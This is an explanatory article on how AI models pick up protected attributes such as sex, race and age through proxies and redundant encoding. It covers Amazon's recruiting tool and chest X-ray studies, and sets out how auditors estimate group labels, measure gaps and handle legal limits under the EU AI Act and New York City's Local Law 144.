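# How AI models infer sensitive attributes nobody gave them, and how to audit for it

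## How a model learns an attribute nobody gave it

AI models often learn facts about people that their developers neither supplied nor knew were in the data. A system that reads chest X-rays can encode information about a patient's race, and a system that ranks résumés can respond to an applicant's ethnicity even with the name removed. Race, sex, age and disability are protected attributes, meaning that law or ethics restricts their use in decisions. A developer who never collected such an attribute may still have built a model that acts on it, and can find out only by auditing the model.

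The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014 and later abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported on it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on résumés Amazon had received over ten years. Each model recognised some 50,000 terms from past résumés.

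The engineers wanted to rank applicants by talent. By 2015 the company had realised that the ranking for software jobs and other technical posts also varied with applicants' sex. Most of the past résumés came from men. The models marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

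Nobody in Dastin's account asked for this. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the offending terms, but Dastin's sources said the edit could not rule out the models sorting candidates in some other discriminatory way. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

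### What training rewards

Most tools of this kind come from supervised learning. Developers collect past examples, each paired with the answer they want the program to reproduce, called the target. The program starts with arbitrary numerical weights on the features of each example, predicts the target, measures its error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over thousands or millions of examples. Because the procedure keeps whatever weights reduce the error, it doesn't distinguish between a feature that causes the outcome and one that is only correlated with it.

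In an invented example, a firm holds 10,000 old résumés, 9,000 from men and 1,000 from women, and it hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women. The word "women's" appears in 200 of the women's résumés and none of the men's, and the firm hired those 200 applicants at the same 5% rate as other women. So 5% of the résumés with the word led to a job, against 9.6% of those without it. A program that learns to predict hiring from these records will put a negative weight on the word, because that makes its predictions more accurate. If the firm had hired men and women at the same rate, the word would not have helped predict hiring, and its weight would have settled near zero.

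The textbook chapter *Classification* defines the best possible score for an applicant as the probability of the outcome given everything in the inputs. Ordinary probability theory lets one split that score by sex, even if sex is not among the inputs:

P(hired | résumé) = P(woman | résumé) × P(hired | résumé, woman) + P(man | résumé) × P(hired | résumé, man)

The protected attribute is part of the best score whether or not anyone supplied it. How much it matters depends on how well the résumé reveals it and whether it helps predict the outcome beyond what the rest of the résumé does. If the résumé reveals the applicant's sex with certainty, one of the first factors is 1 and the other is 0, and the score is the same as if the data had included a column marked "sex".

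A hiring tool can favor men even when hiring rates are not skewed. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman points out that a tool that looks for résumés resembling those in its training data is almost bound to reproduce the existing workforce. In that case, the tool is built to find applicants who resemble a mostly male group.

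Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, studied models that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. In one image collection, PAPILA, the healthy people are younger than the patients, so age predicts the diagnosis. Sharma removed age and sex information from the internal features of three models and retrained a simple glaucoma classifier on what remained. Performance fell in all three. When Sharma matched patients with healthy people of similar age, so that age no longer predicted the diagnosis, removing this information no longer lowered performance. This suggests that the classifiers had been using age as a stand-in for disease, though the matched test rests on only 79 pairs. Further training of one model on the same images nearly doubled how closely its glaucoma score followed age in healthy eyes but left its performance unchanged, so a developer tracking only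 performance would have missed the change.

### Proxies and redundant encoding

A proxy is an input, or combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it. The word "women's" is an obvious proxy. Others are harder to spot, particularly in pictures or free text. An insurer's photograph of a damaged roof may also show expensive cars, and the wording of a claim note may reveal the writer's language background, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes.

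One input can be a proxy for several attributes, but only one of them may make it useful for prediction. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership is correlated with both race and genetic risk, but it probably predicts claims because of the genetic risk. If so, adding membership would not improve a model that already had each applicant's genetic risk, but it would improve a model that had only their race about as much as a model that had neither.

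Most proxies are weak on their own. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which when it was written had a small correlation with being female in the United States, far too small to guess anybody's sex from. But a model can combine many weak proxies to infer the attribute more accurately.

If two groups, A and B, are the same size, and the answer to a yes/no feature is yes for 70% of group A and no for 70% of group B, a guess from that feature alone is right 70% of the time. A majority vote of three such features, independent of one another within each group, is right when at least two indicate the correct group. All three do so with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two do so with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the vote is right 78% of the time. With fifteen such features, at least eight must indicate the correct group, which happens about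 95% of the time. If each feature indicates the correct group only 55% of the time, it takes about 270 of them to reach 95%.

A browsing history can easily hold 270 weak clues, but they are unlikely to all be independent, and clues that overlap add less accuracy. If the fifteen features are all copies of one another, the vote stays at 70%, the accuracy of a single feature. If they come in three sets of five copies, the vote reaches 78%, the same as with three independent features. Real clues fall somewhere between independent clues and exact copies, because a person who visits one gardening site tends to visit others.

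Dependence between features can also make them more informative together than separately. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each split evenly in both groups, but always agree in group A and always disagree in group B. Neither feature alone helps predict the group, but together they identify it without error. An auditor who screens inputs one at a time would therefore pass both.

Computer scientists say a fact is redundantly encoded when it is spread over many inputs and so survives the loss of any one of them. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues gave an early account in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), with online advertising in mind. They argued that deleting the fields for sex and "interested in" from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a person is gay, because the information may be "embedded holographically" in months or years of activity. They cited an informal study that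 predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends. They added that such encodings can have a discriminatory effect without anyone recognising them.

Later work on data from ordinary online activity supports this. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes researchers who inferred age, gender, race, education and income from the browsing histories of 250,000 users. The review *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes another group that started with a table showing which of 55,000 Facebook Likes each user had. The group compressed the table into 100 combined scores and used those to predict a range of personal characteristics, so no single Like had to reveal much by itself.

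### Why leaving the attribute out fails

Fairness through unawareness is the policy of leaving the protected attribute out of a model's inputs and treating the model as neutral for that reason. The policy stops the model from using the attribute directly, but *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) called it "ineffective due to the existence of redundant encodings". The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that the policy reduces explicit bias but leaves proxies such as location in place. According to *Classification*, if a model uses the attribute and developers delete it from a large set of features, retraining will generally produce a model that computes essentially the same function from the remaining features. As the formula for the hiring score shows, the column that names the attribute adds no information once the other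 inputs determine it.

The natural next step, which Amazon took, is to delete the obvious proxies as well. Prince and Schwarcz argue that this mostly makes the model rely on less intuitive proxies, which people are less likely to notice. They add that the problem arises only when a trait predicts the target in a way that the other available data do not capture more directly. Better data can therefore reduce a model's reliance on a proxy where deletion fails. For example, if sex predicts some outcome only because men and women differ in years of training, and the model has each person's years of training, a proxy for sex adds little.

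Statistical tests can also give false reassurance. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), which grew out of work on a classifier for child welfare cases, warns against concluding that a model is fair because the attribute is not statistically significant when added to it. Such a test measures only what the attribute adds after the model has accounted for every other variable. If those variables include good proxies for the attribute, it adds almost nothing, so the test is most likely to find it insignificant when the proxies are strongest.

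*Classification* acknowledges, however, that a small set of features, chosen by hand to be roughly independent of one another, may contain no good proxy for the attribute.

### Measuring what the inputs give away

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a predictor identifies a group. If one applicant in twenty is disabled, a program that always answers "not disabled" is 95% accurate but identifies no disabled applicants. Researchers therefore usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen member of the group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC does not depend on the relative size of the groups or on the cutoff score that separates a yes from a no.

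In the worked example, one feature that matches 70% of the time has an AUC of 0.70. Counting the yes answers over three features raises the AUC to 0.84, and counting them over fifteen raises it to 0.99. The fifteen-feature vote gets 95% of individuals right, so its AUC is not the percentage of correct guesses.

Researchers use AUC to measure both how much a model's features reveal about a person and how well a classifier performs its intended task, often in the same paper. Sharma reports both kinds. The internal features of chest X-ray models predict the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.99, and glaucoma classifiers detect the disease in the age-matched PAPILA eyes with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80.

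### Four findings that are easy to confuse

"The model knows the applicant's sex" can mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Finding | What it means |
|---|---|
| Recoverable | A predictor can work out the attribute from the input better than chance |
| Represented | A predictor can read the attribute from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output |
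| Relied on | The model's output changes when the information about the attribute changes and all else stays fixed |
| Unequal outcome | Groups differ in the decisions they receive or the errors they suffer, whatever the cause |

A hypothetical firm scores résumés in which, at first, only the hobbies section reveals the applicant's sex. Its first tool discards the hobbies before scoring, so sex is recoverable from the résumé but not represented in the tool. The second tool passes the whole résumé through a general-purpose language model, whose activations then contain information about sex, but the final scoring step gives that information no weight. Changing "women's football" to "men's football" doesn't change the score, so sex is represented but not relied on. The third tool deducts half a star for women's football. The women in this year's pool happen to have more experience, which offsets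 the deduction, and the firm interviews 20% of each sex. The tool relies on sex even though interview rates are equal, and every woman who listed women's football still loses half a star.

Unequal outcomes can also arise without the rest of the chain. Suppose that next year the men have more experience than the women. The first tool, which has never processed data on hobbies, now favours men. Years of experience have become a weak proxy for sex, but an employer may also reasonably want to measure them. Whether the tool relies on sex now depends on what one holds fixed, which is why the definition requires holding everything else fixed.

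In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) use this point to challenge the common assumption that a represented attribute is a sign of bias. Suppose a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another group of equal size, and a model's internal state records only whether the patient is ill. Someone who guesses "first group" for every ill patient and "second group" for every healthy one will be right 60% of the time. By the definition, the model therefore represents the group, even though it holds only the diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues also tested the effect of forcing the internal representation to look the same for both groups. On a benchmark called Dutch, this reduced the gap in favourable decisions from 0.30 to 0.01 but increased the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31.

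Published claims sometimes go beyond their evidence. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) turned more than a million Reddit comments into numerical vectors and trained simple classifiers to predict what the writers had declared about themselves elsewhere on the site. The classifiers clearly did better than always guessing the most common group. Gender was the easiest trait to predict, followed closely by being from the United States and being under 25. The results look stronger than they otherwise would because Agarwalla and Sayer first searched for promising combinations of forum and trait, and because some commenters state their sex outright. Even so, the study is fair evidence that such traits can be recovered from casual writing. Agarwalla and Sayer also suggest that large language models may be making similar inferences implicitly. That may well be true, but a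 classifier trained on comments cannot establish what those models represent.

In *LLMs Infer Protected Attributes Beyond Proxy Features*, Staufer varied the tone, spelling errors and local references in thousands of job-related prompts and found, in initial results, that a language model's recommendations shifted. This is evidence that the output depends on those cues. It does not alone show that the cues matter because they convey a protected attribute, and the experiment deliberately assumed no link between particular cues and particular groups.

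Amazon's tool fits the scheme only in part. Dastin's sources say it relied on a cue, the word "women's". Dastin doesn't report how often the tool favoured men or women, so the size of any unequal outcome is unknown.

Negative results deserve more caution than positive ones. A predictor that recovers an attribute from a model's activations proves that the information is there, but one that fails may just be the wrong kind. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* points out that another predictor could pick up a relationship the first one missed.

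### Inferring a fact and repeating one

A language model may state that a named politician is Catholic because that fact was in its training data. It may also guess from an anonymous essay that the writer is Catholic. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe the model as a data store when it repeats a memorised fact and as an inference engine when it infers one. One of their examples of inference is a social-media trend of April 2025, in which people uploaded photographs of dim bars and random street corners to ChatGPT and often got the correct location. They also classified 48.4% of 1,322 AI privacy papers from the previous decade as being about leakage of training data, and 5.8% as being about inference of attributes.

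Memorisation and inference need different remedies. Deleting a person's records and retraining the model can remove what it memorised about them. This does little to prevent inference, because the model applies patterns learned from other people's data to the input it receives.

Telling them apart is hard because fluent models can produce true text they have never seen. A model cannot have memorised what was not in its training data, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare how often a model reproduces passages from its training data with how often it reproduces comparable passages from outside it. They treat only the excess as evidence of memorisation. When they gave the language model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, it completed the next ten tokens (words or parts of words) exactly in 7.54% of cases where the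 passage was in its training data and 1.84% of cases where it was not, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. They also tested a published method that searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. With it, they got Llama 2 13B to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained.

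The same comparison applies to attributes. If a model identifies the sex or age of people absent from its training data as reliably as it does for people in it, memorisation is not needed to explain the result.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) provides evidence from chest X-rays that demographic encoding and leakage can vary independently. All three models in the study represented the patient's sex, with AUCs from 0.89 to 1.00 on the CheXpert image collection. Within each model, how strongly it represented a patient's demographics did not predict how vulnerable that patient was to leakage, and all 72 associations tested on that collection were equivalent to zero. The model with the strongest demographic encoding overall also leaked the most, but a ranking of three models is weak evidence either way.

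## Getting group labels and comparing outcomes

An audit usually starts by sorting the people a model has made decisions about into groups and comparing how often each group received a favourable decision, or how often the model was wrong about its members. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's workings, only its outputs and a record of who belongs to which group, but that record is often missing. A firm that left ethnicity out of its model for the sake of fairness may never have recorded it, in which case it can't check whether the model treats ethnic groups differently.

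### Where group labels come from

The most direct way to get group labels is to ask people. Self-report is the usual standard for race, ethnicity and disability, but many people decline to answer. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 published bias audits of hiring tools. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, applicants without this information far outnumbered those with it.

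An auditor can also link the decisions to someone else's records, such as hospital files or payroll. This avoids a new survey, but those records have gaps too. Li, Mosaddegh and colleagues (2026), in *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study*, examined the records of 5,309 children whom two Atlanta hospitals treated for staph infections between 2002 and 2015. Race was missing for 3.7% of the children, and ethnicity (Hispanic or not) was missing for 30.3%. Children with no recorded ethnicity were more often on public insurance than those with one (67% against 56%) and lived in neighbourhoods with lower household incomes (about $50,000 a year against $61,000). An auditor who dropped them would be left with patients who were better off than the full group.

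When neither method works, the auditor can estimate each person's group from other facts, most often surname and address.

| Source of labels | What it costs | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A survey, and people's willingness to answer | Those who decline may differ from those who answer; some people answer differently on different forms |
| Linked records | Permission to combine files, and details that identify the same person in both | False matches, outdated categories, and entries that a clerk guessed |
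| Estimation | Little money, but it needs names and addresses | Wrong for many individuals, and more often wrong for some groups than for others |

### Estimating a group from surname and address

The standard technique in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts from the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, and adjusts that share by how common each group is where the person lives. Census figures supply both. For each group, the formula is:

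P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose that 60% of the people with some surname belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2. The applicant's area is home to 0.02% of the country's group 1 members and 0.08% of its group 2 members. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.60 × 0.0002 = 0.00012 for group 1 and 0.40 × 0.0008 = 0.00032 for group 2. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.00044, gives a probability of 27% for group 1 and 73% for group 2. Group 1 was more likely based on the surname alone, but adding the address makes group 2 more likely, because its members are four times as likely to live in that area.

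The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a group. That assumption fails if, for example, families with a particular surname came from one town and settled in one district. Errors can also occur when a person takes a spouse's surname that is typical of a different group. Li and colleagues add that counts for small minorities in small areas may be too sparse to be stable.

Li and colleagues tested four of their own estimation methods on the Atlanta records, using each child's age, sex, insurance and neighbourhood statistics but not surnames. The most accurate method labelled 91% of the test children correctly as Hispanic or not, but the four methods found only 16% to 33% of the Hispanic children. The published error rates imply that about one test child in ten was Hispanic, so labelling every child non-Hispanic would have been about 90% accurate. The test covered only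 children with complete records. Accuracy could be lower for children whose ethnicity was missing, the ones who need estimates.

### What the law allows an auditor to collect

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data except on narrow grounds. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, so an auditor in the EU can compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules but needs an exception to compare ethnic groups or to compare disabled people with others.

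The EU AI Act provides one. Article 10(5) originally let providers of high-risk AI systems (the companies that develop or market them) use special-category data to detect and correct bias. It did not cover deployers (the organisations that use these systems) or anyone working with AI outside the high-risk class. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The new article extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble justifies including systems that are not high-risk by noting that a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences can shut some groups out of public services.

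The permission is still narrow. The European Commission had proposed to require only that the processing be "necessary". In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities advised keeping the stricter test, as the National Law Review reported, and according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) the legislators restored it. So the processing must be strictly necessary, and the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* sets six conditions:

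- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organisation applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
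- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

The ban on access by other parties could complicate an audit by an outside firm, which may have to work within the organisation's own systems or see only the totals for each group. The article also states that it does not require deployers, or organisations whose AI is outside the high-risk class, to look for bias, so under this rule they can choose not to collect the labels.

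Estimating the labels doesn't avoid the legal problem. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, argues that a guessed ethnicity is sensitive data even if the guess is wrong, because the GDPR covers personal data whether or not they are true. The surname and postcode behind the guess can become sensitive too, because the European Court of Justice has held that data count as sensitive if they can indirectly reveal a sensitive fact. Some legal scholars would limit this to data that reveal such facts reliably, so a postcode's status would depend on how good the estimate is. Others would count only data that somebody processes to learn the sensitive fact, which would still include the data an auditor uses to estimate ethnicity. Papageorgiou was writing about Article 10(5), but Article 4a keeps the strict-necessity test that the analysis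 depends on.

In the United States, federal rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about their race, with mortgages the main exception. This helps explain why it became common there to estimate race from surname and address.

### Two ways to measure a gap

Once the auditor has labels, the simplest comparison is the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate for the most favoured group. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

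US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, under which they generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. It is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and it doesn't account for sample size. With 100 applicants of each sex, the 95% confidence interval for that 10-point gap runs from about 4 points in the women's favour to 24 points in the men's, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 of each, it runs from about 6 to 14 points in the men's favour.

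A ratio of pass rates can also look harmless when nearly everyone passes. If a fraud filter clears 99% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio is 0.97, but members of the second group are four times as likely to be stopped.

Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were right. Error-rate gaps are differences in how often the model is wrong about each group, and calculating them requires a record of the correct answers. In the invented example below, a model checks the X-rays of 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients for disease, and "cleared" means it reported none.

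| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 500 | 100 |
| Ill but cleared | 50 | 20 |
| Healthy | 500 | 900 |
| Healthy and cleared | 400 | 720 |
| Share of ill patients cleared | 10% | 20% |
| Share of cleared patients who are ill | 11% | 3% |

The model misses 20% of the younger patients who are ill and 10% of the older ones, a gap of 10 percentage points against the young. But a younger patient whom the model clears is less likely to be ill than an older one, 3% against 11%, because fewer young people are ill to begin with. Both comparisons are correct but they favour different groups, so an auditor has to choose between them by asking which mistake does the harm. If a hospital uses the tool to decide who sees a doctor first, the harm falls on ill patients sent to the back of the queue, and the share of ill patients the model misses is the better measure.

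### How wrong labels hide or exaggerate a gap

Suppose a tool selects 50% of group 1 and 35% of group 2, a ratio of 0.70. Each group has 1,000 applicants, and the auditor's estimated labels place a random 20% of each group in the other. The 1,000 people labelled as group 1 then include 800 true members, of whom the tool selected 400, and 200 members of group 2, of whom it selected 70, so their selection rate is 47%. The same calculation gives 38% for the people labelled as group 2. The measured ratio is therefore 0.81, so the tool appears to meet the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80 even though its true ratio is below it.

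Random mistakes like these mix the groups together and pull their rates towards each other, but mistakes connected to the decision can push the rates apart. Suppose a tool selects 50% of applicants from area A and 30% from area B, regardless of group. The groups are the same size, with 70% of group 1 living in A and 70% of group 2 in B. The true selection rates are 44% and 36%, a ratio of 0.82. An auditor who labels everyone in A as group 1 and everyone in B as group 2 will measure 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.60, so the tool will appear to fail when it actually passes.

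One remedy is to use the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each person to a single group. A resident of area A counts as 0.7 of a member of group 1 and 0.3 of a member of group 2, and a resident of area B counts as the reverse. In this example, that recovers the true rates of 44% and 36% exactly.

It does so only because the tool's decisions depend entirely on area. Suppose the tool instead ignores area, infers group membership from something else, such as the languages on a résumé, and selects 50% of group 1 and 35% of group 2 in both areas. The weighted rates are then 43.7% and 41.3%, a gap of 2.4 points when the true gap is 15. Weighting therefore works badly when a model uses a signal that the auditor's estimate lacks, and this audit is meant to catch such models. An auditor who can get even a few hundred self-reports from the same applicants can check how far off the estimates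 are.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

Even with good group labels, an audit can fail if it compares the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the standard example. It studied a commercial tool that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The tool did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, on the assumption that the patients who cost the most would need the most help.

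They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Black and white patients with the same predicted cost had similar actual costs, so an auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and had 26% more chronic illnesses at the score that triggered automatic enrolment in the programme. This was because spending was about $1,800 a year lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, partly due to Black patients' poorer access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

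The unequal outcomes here came from the choice of target, so a tool that predicted cost perfectly would have had the same fault. These outcomes don't show that the tool represented race or relied on it.

The follow-up supported that diagnosis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its patients and found the same pattern. When it and the researchers predicted a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, the excess of illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. The 2021 *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, by Obermeyer and colleagues, describes similar mistakes in other health tools and advises auditors to write down what a tool should predict before looking at what it does predict.

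In medical imaging, the target may be right but recorded unreliably. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined, with more than 700,000 images in total. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients the model marked as having no disease. In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection that recorded race and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Some combinations of these groups had even higher rates. For example, Hispanic women were underdiagnosed more often than white women.

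Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues generally found that the groups with the most missed disease had the fewest false alarms, so the errors leaned towards calling these patients healthy. A model that was just less accurate for these groups would also have found disease in more of their healthy patients. Among the patients the model cleared, a smaller share of women than men were ill, and a smaller share of younger patients than older ones, which is the same reversal as in the invented example. In the smallest of the three collections, by contrast, the model missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80, though the estimate for the over-80s rests on only 37 images that the collection labelled as clear of disease.

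Patients were classed as ill or healthy using diagnoses that software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledged that both the software and the radiologists may have been biased. If doctors overlook a disease more often in women, some ill women are recorded as healthy, and a model that overlooks the same women is scored as correct.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker made this point in a 2022 reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they shared any bias. They argued that nobody could tell how much of the measured gap came from the models and how much from the records without knowing what that bias was. The 2021 study remains good evidence that the models disagreed with the recorded diagnoses more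 often for some groups. To find out whether the models missed more real disease in those groups, an auditor would need diagnoses from a better source, such as new readings by a panel of radiologists or the patients' later medical history.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city must have the tools independently audited every year, post a summary of the audit on their websites, and notify candidates.

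The audits measure selection-rate ratios, which the law calls impact ratios, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They do not cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

When a tool gives applicants a score instead of a yes or a no, as some do, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The result can differ greatly from what happens in hiring. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The audit's ratio is 1.0, meaning the two groups did equally well. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 75 of them are men, it interviews 15% of the men and 5% of the women. The ratio of those interview rates, which is the one that matters to the applicants, is 0.33.

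Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 53% reported at least one ratio below 0.8. All of those low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. *Null Compliance*, which covered a smaller set of 13 reports, found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. This is compatible with the 53% figure because one audit contains many ratios.

Missing labels make the published ratios less certain. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if everyone with an unknown group belonged to the group in question. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known members, and *x* applicants have no label, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). In the earlier example, the tool advanced 40 of 100 women. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 40 ÷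 150 = 27% to 90 ÷ 150 = 60%. The men's rate was 50%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, compared with the reported 0.8.

On this calculation, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is close to a worst case, because the unlabelled applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unlabelled applicants had the same mix of groups as the labelled ones, the figure was 28%.

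An employer may publish an audit based on data that has little to do with that employer. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers and several kinds of job. It also lets them use invented "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16% of the audit reports did so. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results don't show how the tool treats anyone.

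Enforcement was weak at first. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state's auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. These were possible failures to meet the law's requirements on matters such as the independence of a company's auditor, the data and method, and public posting, and they don't show that the tools discriminated.

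Complaints are also a poor way to find violations of this kind, because applicants rarely know how a tool scored them or anybody else. The department nonetheless declined to look for violations that nobody had reported, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that non-compliance was widespread. This account comes from *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts these bias audits. The department fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of published audits.

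The city may now be stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reported that the department had a new commissioner, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division. It named algorithmic decision-making as an early focus and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### Which signal produced the gap

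An audit that compares outcomes can't identify the cause of a gap, even with complete labels and accurate data. The tool that advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women might penalise the word "women's", as Amazon's did, or reward experience that more of the men have.

The tool might also treat men and women identically. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for two different jobs, and the tool advances 60% of applicants for the first and 20% for the second. If 75 of the men and 50 of the women apply for the first job and the rest apply for the second, the tool advances 45 + 5 = 50 men and 30 + 10 = 40 women. Men and women advance at the same rate within each job, but an audit that pools the two jobs would still report a ratio of 0.8. In 62% of the Local Law 144 audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job.

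An auditor who knows which job each person applied for can compare men and women who applied for the same job, and so tell whether job choice explains the difference in outcomes. The same method works for experience or any other recorded factor, but not for a signal that nobody thought to record, such as a turn of phrase in a cover letter or a pattern in an X-ray. To find that kind of signal, the auditor has to examine the inputs themselves.

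## Testing whether images reveal the attribute

An auditor can test whether images reveal a protected attribute by training a separate model to predict it from the images alone. The training labels are each patient's recorded race, sex or age, and the auditor measures the model's AUC on patients left out of training. A high AUC shows that the attribute can be recovered from the images, but it does not show which image features reveal it.

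Three more steps help show what the predictor is using. The auditor runs it on images from other hospitals, in case it has learned a quirk of one hospital, such as a marker that the hospital puts on its films. The auditor also lists facts that might explain the result, such as the patients' weight or illnesses, and measures how well those facts predict the attribute without any image. Finally, the auditor blurs, crops or otherwise degrades the images to find out which parts the predictor needs.

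### Predicting race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues took all of these steps in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). Earlier studies had found that models made more errors for some racial groups even when the X-ray was the only input. Radiologists widely believed that a patient's race was almost impossible to tell from an X-ray.

The study used nine image collections. Three held about 680,000 chest X-rays of some 209,000 patients: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. The others held chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand. The race labels were self-reported. The predictors distinguished Black, white and Asian patients on chest X-rays, and Black from white patients on the other images. The researchers left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded Hispanic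 ethnicity differently.

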